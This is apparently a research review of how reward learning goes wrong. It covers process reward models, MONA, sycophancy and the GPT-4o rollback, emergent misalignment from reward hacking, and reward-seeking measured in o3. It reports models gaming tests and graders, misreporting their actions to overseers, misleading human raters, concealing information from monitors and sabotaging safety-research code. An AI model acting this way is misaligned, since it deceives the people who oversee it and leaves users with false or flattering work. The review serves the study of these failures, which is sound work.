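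Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. On problems from AIME 2025, the original policy averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641. When another language model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% wasn't necessarily better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed.

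The experiment was an unusually hard test of process supervision. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solves almost no AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and a policy that can't get reward by solving problems is more likely to learn to exploit the reward instead. A stronger policy on easier problems might do better. The result does show that a model can get a perfect average step score without solving any problems.

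The Qwen model checks some of the mathematics, so Tiwari and colleagues go too far in concluding that process reward models work as "fluency detectors". When they changed the numbers in a question but left the solution as it was, the model's score fell by 0.85 on average. When they deleted the question, the score fell by only 0.07. A model whose score changes so little without the question can detect an error in a step, but it can't judge whether the step makes progress. This explains the empty sentence better than a preference for fluent prose does.

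According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process reward models typically generalised badly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

### Combining step scores with other checks

Outcome checks and step checks fail on different solutions. An answer key accepts the baker's cancelling errors but rejects an empty sentence, and a good process reward model may do the opposite. Requiring a solution to pass both checks would catch both faults. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to control when step scores count, on the grounds that policies trained directly on those scores can exploit the scorer's quirks.

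A combined reward can still fail to catch a solution that has a correct answer but plausible, wrong steps. On tasks without an answer key, the outcome reward also has to come from a learned model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome reward models as more resistant to hacking than process reward models and hand-written rules, because they rely on known answers. That reasoning applies to mathematics but not to the reward models that RLHF uses to judge whether a reply is tactful, because those learn from preferences.

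Another approach replaces the learned step checker with an exact one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back for steps the weakness that automatic checks had removed for answers. Its method builds solutions out of program components and checks each one against a declared specification of its inputs and outputs. These checks need no step labels and no learned scorer that the policy could exploit. But a component meant to return a person's age may pass its check by returning a whole number, even if the age is wrong.

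Most tasks don't divide into components like that. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on process rewards still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. It trains a step checker for models that answer questions by searching documents. The checker judges whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it, and it writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for laboratory protocols in biology, predicting whether each step is right, what type of error it contains and whether the whole protocol is sound. These projects broaden what a step checker can judge, but ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether the checker stays reliable when a policy is trained against it.

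### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Reward hacking can also take several steps, with an early one setting up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this even when a reward model scores every step, because it credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" and comes from Google DeepMind. At step $i$, the two methods maximise different quantities:

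$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The approval $a_i$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be. The overseer can look far ahead, but the actual results of later steps never affect the reward for earlier ones.

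In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. Suppose the judge gives both easy and thorough tests 0.9, and the program then passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two scores, which gives 1.9 for the easy tests and 1.5 for the thorough ones, so the model is rewarded more for writing easy tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.9 in both cases, so the model gets no extra reward at that step for making the tests easy.

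With ordinary training, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The pattern held across ten runs of each method, with the same judge and the same rewards. Farquhar and colleagues had made the task harder by prompting the model to behave like a bad programmer, because it could otherwise solve most of the problems.

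In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the rewritten applications never mentioned nationality but still conveyed it indirectly, and the model's decisions depended on it. Under MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

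A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead, and the model still didn't mention it. Penalising a model's visible reasoning may still teach it not to state its intent, which would make reward-seeking harder to find in reasoning traces. For R1, DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward model only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but applied its safety model to both the reasoning and the summary.

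MONA lowers performance when a good strategy looks bad in advance, because it discourages strategies that people can't foresee, whether they are good or bad. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by foresight would have discouraged that move. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. They don't measure this loss on realistic tasks. In early 2025 they advised developers to rely on better monitoring instead, because the systems of the time weren't dangerous enough to justify the loss.

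The loss in performance also depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, but could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task as intended. With very noisy approval, it needed to look further ahead to succeed, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera. A range of horizons in between still worked well, so developers needn't choose between optimizing over one step and over the whole task.

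Approval of a step must not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten loan application by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and rewarding the result. The model soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy, and the hacking returned. Many process reward models get their labels similarly, from continuations that reach the right answer, and the *MONA* paper rules out such labels. A developer who wants MONA's protection needs judgements from people or from a model that predicts usefulness without seeing the result.

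MONA also does nothing to prevent hacks that take a single step. A chatbot can flatter a user in one reply, and a programming model can write code that hard-codes the expected answer to each test. MONA is aimed at agents, and would therefore make little difference to most of the faults that RLHF produces in conversation.

### When the account doesn't match the actions

A solution to an arithmetic problem is all text, so a step checker can read everything it has to judge. An agent also acts, and its description of what it did may be false. In Shin's file-opening experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions to open the files one at a time but took a shortcut every time, such as processing them in a single batch. Shin's Compliance Gap, the difference between how often a model agrees to follow a procedure and how often it does so, was therefore 100 percentage points. A process reward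 model that read only the written account would have rewarded every step.

Nine human raters who saw only the models' written output also recognised none of the 15 sessions in which a model had really followed the instructions. Their agreement with one another was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI auditors recognised 40% of these sessions, and the best auditor recognised 60%.

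Shin offers two theorems to explain this. According to the first, a gap is inevitable if training rewards text without observing behaviour. Two sessions that end in the same report earn the same reward, so training gives a model no reason to prefer the slower, honest one. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't cover agent training where an automatic check examines the model's actions. The second theorem uses the information-theoretic result that no analysis of a text can extract more information about the actions than the text contains. If a model writes the same report whether or not it opened the files, nobody can distinguish the two cases by reading it, but a careful reader could learn something if the reports differ even slightly. The theorem therefore supports Shin's milder conclusion, that text alone is unreliable, better than the claim that the gap is undetectable.

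The remedy is to score the log of the agent's actions, which the surrounding software records independently of what the model writes. Shin's benchmark uses this method, and its files also contain planted errors to test whether the model read what it opened.

We can check in a log whether an agent opened fifty files, but not whether opening them was sensible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of a single agent action is rarely clear-cut, so process reward models for agents have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. The same dependence on outcomes brought the hacking back in the loan experiment.

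## What if the human feedback itself is wrong?

If raters consistently prefer a worse answer, RLHF trains the model to give that answer, and KL anchoring, ensembles and process supervision don't correct the mistake. This is the critics' strongest argument, because a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly also learns their errors. There is good evidence that raters miss serious flaws and sometimes favour replies that agree with the user. But the preference for agreement is weak on average and depends on who gives the feedback. Newer models are also much less sycophantic than older ones.

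### How training amplifies a small bias

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply then scores about 0.41 points higher. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. Every reward model in an ensemble fitted to the same choices would have the same gap.

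Anchoring slows the spread of the mistake. If the starting model agrees with such users 20% of the time, the best policy does so 27% of the time at a beta of 1 and 94% of the time at a beta of 0.1. Process supervision helps only if raters can recognise the faulty step. Agreement between raters isn't very reassuring either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias that agreement checks miss.

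*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a model agree more with a false belief exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for the starting model's agreeing replies than for its correcting ones. With very light training, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. With heavier training, the highest-scoring replies matter most.

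Suppose a model has one way of correcting the user and ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing replies to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is grossly flattering, only 1% of the time. The agreeing replies score slightly lower than the correction on average, so very light training, with a high beta, reduces agreement. Once beta falls below about 10, however, the gain in the nine milder replies outweighs the drop in the tenth, and agreement rises as subtle flattery replaces the obvious kind.

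Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score replies that agree with the user above replies that correct them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

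### What raters miss and what they prefer

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested how often people spot planted flaws in summaries. At OpenAI's request, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hard-to-spot flaw. Other people, given no time limit, found that flaw only 27% of the time. A rater comparing two such summaries would often have to choose on other grounds, such as how well they read.

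Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreeing with the user in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthfulness.

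Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a hard test, because the researchers had selected each false reply from 4,096 attempts and the raters couldn't look anything up.

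A preference for agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each response agreed with it. This table shows how often raters' preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

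| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The bias was largest when website users judged replies to their own mistaken moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. The result fits this conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

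*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) claims that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug" because no amount of preference data can eliminate it. That is true if the additional ratings come from the same biased source. But the table shows that raters in Community Alignment, who were also asked to choose the best response, had almost no overall preference for agreement. The choice of raters and instructions can therefore reduce the bias.

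### Do models learn to mislead raters?

Besides learning to say what raters like, a policy might learn to make its errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. To compare each model before and after reinforcement learning, the study gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

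| Task and source of reward | Raters' errors, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference data | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were barely more accurate. The story model fabricated more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests raters tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

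The story experiments had a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of questions could no longer be answered. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. As a result, the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly.

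Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preference data, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but doesn't by itself explain why its accuracy fell in the original run.

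Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The programming result is probably the more reliable of the two, though its code also cut off about a third of the prompts, and its reward came from simple tests instead of a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues' work is good evidence that a policy can learn to fool people when its grader can't check the facts. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in released systems trained on users' feedback.

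### Sycophancy before preference training

Some sycophancy comes from training that happens before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three open model families (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). On three sycophancy tests, the models' scores after fine-tuning on example answers were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from training on verifiable rewards.

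This weakens the case against RLHF, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a source of bias. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the smaller models may have copied a bias that began in that training. In all three families, the responses that raters or AI judges preferred also produced more of the internal activity that Yang and colleagues associated with sycophancy than the rejected responses did.

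Researchers also disagree about whether models give in to pressure before any fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers under pressure at this stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of open models and found this behaviour largely absent before fine-tuning, but present in every version after fine-tuning or preference training. Models that have only learned to predict text often give incoherent replies in conversation, so the results may depend on how researchers prompt them and which replies they discard.

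A KL penalty tends to preserve any sycophancy already in the starting model, unless the reward strongly favours correction.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a ChatGPT update that gave users' approval more influence over GPT-4o, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

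OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and included changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but it judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

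In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users went well. It also planned an optional early testing phase.

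This could be read as a tuning error that OpenAI fixed within days. The main reward signal had restrained sycophancy before the update, so training with human feedback needn't produce a model this flattering. A critic would reply that users already liked agreement before the update, and that withdrawing it didn't change that. The bias will return whenever a developer gives approval more weight.

Both accounts of the episode are plausible and compatible. Whether developers will keep resisting the bias is still disputed. Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to benefit when a sycophantic model increases engagement, while users bear most of the risks. Better tests make an accident like the one in April 2025 less likely, but they don't remove that incentive.

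### Improving the feedback

One remedy is to help raters find errors. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw eight model-written criticisms of a summary found its planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without the criticisms. They still missed more than half of the flaws, but the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, with almost no increase in the share of invalid ones.

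The growth claim depends on whether such help can keep up with stronger models. In this study, larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but they improved even faster at criticising their own work. That is encouraging, though the models are now old and were trained on human examples. Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning. They also found no clear sign that the models were getting better at explaining all the flaws they could detect.

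Another approach is to tell an AI judge what to value. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model scored. Its choices became less sycophantic, though there was still room to improve on the hardest misconceptions. On those, the reward model without this request picked a reply endorsing the misconception about 75% of the time when choosing from 4,096 replies by a model told to be sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge.

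Written principles can also contain the bias they are meant to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained one small Llama model on each rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite value. Models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite ones. The gap was small but grew throughout training. With randomly chosen values, the gap went in both directions. A developer can at least read a rubric and delete the offending line, which isn't possible with a preference hidden in thousands of ratings.

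Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a false belief stops training from increasing sycophancy, while changing the policy as little as possible. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 points would keep the rate at 20% for any beta. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used a similar penalty, based on a reward model's internal activity, and reduced sycophancy when the adjusted reward was used to choose among replies. But developers must reliably detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

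Targeted training data has produced one of the clearest improvements in a released model. Anthropic added synthetic examples of relationship guidance to the training of Claude Opus 4.7, and its sycophancy rate on that subject was half that of Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in other subjects rather than moving into them, which is some evidence against the no-repair claim. The training could still have introduced a different fault, such as contradicting users who are right.

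### How sycophantic are recent models?

Sycophancy rates have fallen a lot since GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a score of 14.5, GPT-5's main model 5.2 and its reasoning model 4 (lower is better). A companion listing, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, shows that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early trials of GPT-5's main model. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check.

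The remaining sycophancy varies by subject. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to examine conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison, 2026). A rater would struggle to identify the right answer on these subjects, and Claude usually gets only one side's account of a relationship.

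Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 3,298 prompts. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.9%. The prompts were artificial, so these aren't the rates in everyday use, but the wide range suggests that developers' choices matter a lot.

Every model became more sycophantic when the researchers placed a short profile of the user before the prompt. The increase averaged 7 percentage points, but it was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Chatbots increasingly retain information about their users, so a low rate in a test without such a profile may underestimate how often they flatter the users they have the most information about.

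## Do the fixes hold in large training runs?

The fixes hold only partly. Anthropic found three ways to stop reward hacking from leading to worse misconduct, and OpenAI improved a model's behaviour on dozens of tests by changing 5% of its training data. But some repaired models still misbehave in situations that resemble the original training, and during one large OpenAI run a model became more responsive to its predictions of what its grader would reward. None of the remedies that worked was a KL penalty or a reward-model ensemble.

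Most of this evidence concerns verifiable rewards, because the models learned to cheat automatic checks on coding tasks. Human feedback appears mainly in the RLHF that developers applied afterwards as a repair. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits used written criteria to judge responses, which falls between verifiable rewards and human feedback.

### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat in those environments, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the model on synthetic documents, such as made-up articles, that described them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks with known loopholes.

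The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. It tried to sabotage safety-research code in 12% of trials. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader misconduct.

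A common explanation is that models learn from ordinary text which traits go together. If people in that text who cheat on tests also tend to lie, training a model to cheat may make it act like that sort of person in general. This matters for the argument about tolerable error rates, because a developer who accepts some faked test results may also be accepting sabotage.

It is less clear how reliably the misconduct spreads. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them in most runs, but the broader misconduct was inconsistent. It was highest in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the cheats from documents. In one run, that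 model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials, though its average across six tests was only 12.8%. The average also rose slightly in an otherwise identical run without loopholes, so cheating may not explain all of the increase. Misconduct hardly increased in the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, when it learned about the cheats from its prompt.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, so that cheating earned more reward than honest work. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

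### Why RLHF repaired the chatbot but not the agent

Anthropic's researchers tried to repair their misaligned model with ordinary RLHF on chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that looked like chats but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted over several steps.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning compares only the responses a model produces during training. A chat prompt asking for advice gives the model no chance to sabotage a codebase, so training never rewards honest coding over dishonest coding. Good behaviour might still spread from chats to agentic work, as bad behaviour had spread from coding, but the policy can earn full reward by behaving well only in chats.

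Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless chat and code with undisclosed security holes. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data:

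| Insecure code in training data | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Training on the insecure code first and harmless chat afterwards didn't reliably help either, since models could still give misaligned answers to code-like prompts after 10,000 chat examples. These experiments trained models to imitate example answers and didn't use reinforcement learning, so the rates may not apply to a production run. But they show that a model can pass the usual safety tests while the fault remains, which makes it hard to tell whether a fix has removed the fault or only moved it to prompts the tests don't cover.

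### The remedies that worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the misconduct didn't spread if they prevented the model from cheating. Jose and Stastny trained control models in a version of their environment without loopholes, and those models stayed much better behaved. But loopholes are hard to find. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested models in four games with deliberate flaws, such as a score field that the model could alter. Models often learned to exploit the flaws while their ordinary performance stayed level or even improved, so a developer who monitored only performance would have missed the problem.

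IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models in some of these games found an exploit by chance, received a reward and then used it more and more. The ICML paper also found that exploits could pass to models trained on the cheating model's answers. In several cases, exploits persisted more in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had copied them. Fixing an environment therefore may not repair the models already trained in it, or those trained on their output.

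Anthropic's second successful fix was to widen the RLHF prompts beyond ordinary chat. Chat prompts alone had not fixed the agent's behavior, and the wider set does so only for the kinds of situation that developers think to include.

The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. Cheating when it is allowed is little evidence of someone's character, much as bluffing at poker is little evidence that they lie to friends, so the model can learn to cheat without also learning to be dishonest elsewhere. Anthropic has since used the method in production training, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

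Inoculation prompting limits the damage from reward hacking without stopping it, and the evidence for it is mixed:

- In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models cheated but were about as well behaved otherwise as models that had never learned to cheat.
- Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. Two of their tests showed the most misalignment in models trained with inoculation prompts. Their 7-billion-parameter model had shown little misalignment to begin with in this setting, so there wasn't much for the method to remove.
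- Dubiński and colleagues found that it could leave misalignment that reappeared when a prompt resembled the inoculation line, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning began. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse that view and defended it in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how cheating would affect it. The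 experiment used one model and far less text than a company could use, so a larger effort might work better.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares penalising cheating directly, filtering the earlier training examples and inoculation prompting. All three reduced hacking to below 20%, but penalties and filtering did less harm to performance on the real task than inoculation prompting. All three require some way to detect cheating or determine a response's true reward.

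*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tests similar methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One of its two environments partly rewards sycophancy in medical conversations, which is closer to the usual worries about RLHF. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole. That is encouraging for developers who can detect sycophancy reliably, but sycophancy is harder to detect than an altered test file.

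### Did a KL penalty help?

Golechha and colleagues tested KL penalties with beta between 0 and 0.1. A weaker penalty helped models learn to cheat sooner, but most models still learned to cheat with a penalty in place. The penalty also didn't reliably limit the wider misconduct. When its prompt described the cheats, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 4.0% across the six misalignment tests with no penalty and 4.3% with a beta of 0.02.

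By a rough calculation, going from cheating in 1% of responses to cheating in nearly all of them adds a KL penalty of only about 0.46 points, even at a beta of 0.1, while passing the tests earned 4 points. A penalty large enough to outweigh that reward would also have blocked much useful learning.

The penalty may also make cheating harder to monitor while doing little to prevent it. In a comparison of two runs, the model trained with a beta of 0.02 more often cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues don't claim that the penalty caused this, because they haven't repeated the comparison with more runs. An ensemble of reward models would not have helped here, since automatic tests supplied the main reward.

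### Measuring what a model is trying to please

Besides specific cheats, a model might also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, which is called reward-seeking. In one example from OpenAI's o3 training run, the model disregarded a user's request for an odd number when a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do as its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore set the two in conflict. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on fictional documents:

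1. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty.
2. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish.

The difference between the copies measures how far behaviour follows the grader. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't have been enough, because a model might reasonably infer that its developers wanted the same thing. This table shows how often each copy broke its promise at two points in the o3 run:

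| Stage of o3 training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what its documents said the grader rewarded, regardless of what OpenAI's leaders wanted. It usually kept its promise if it thought the grader rewarded honesty. The documents didn't teach it to break promises, since it had done so at close to the 87% rate before reading them. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, showed the same pattern.

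The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. At each of four points in the run, they trained 36 copies of the model, covering different preferences and pairs of authorities, including users and a fictional European law. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preference grew during training, but results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others.

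To check the method, they applied it to models trained to please a known party. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leaders, but was less reliable for one trained to please users, whose choices slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

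This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim that more optimisation makes the problem worse. It has several limits:

- The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released in 2025.
- The evidence of growth comes from one training run, with four versions for coding style and two for honesty.
- The tasks were mostly short, and models didn't always recall the documents when it mattered.
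- The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small difference in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed.

Jose and Stastny's experiment is another reason for caution because their documents changed what a model said about cheating without producing the expected change in how it responded to later training. The o3 study is less vulnerable to this problem because it measured actions and compared versions trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that neither this nor the other explanations they tested adequately accounted for the trend.

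### What safety training did to o3

OpenAI examined the same o3 run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation described in the prompt. The model wasn't trained on alignment tests, but during its capabilities training, the share of its responses to such tests that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

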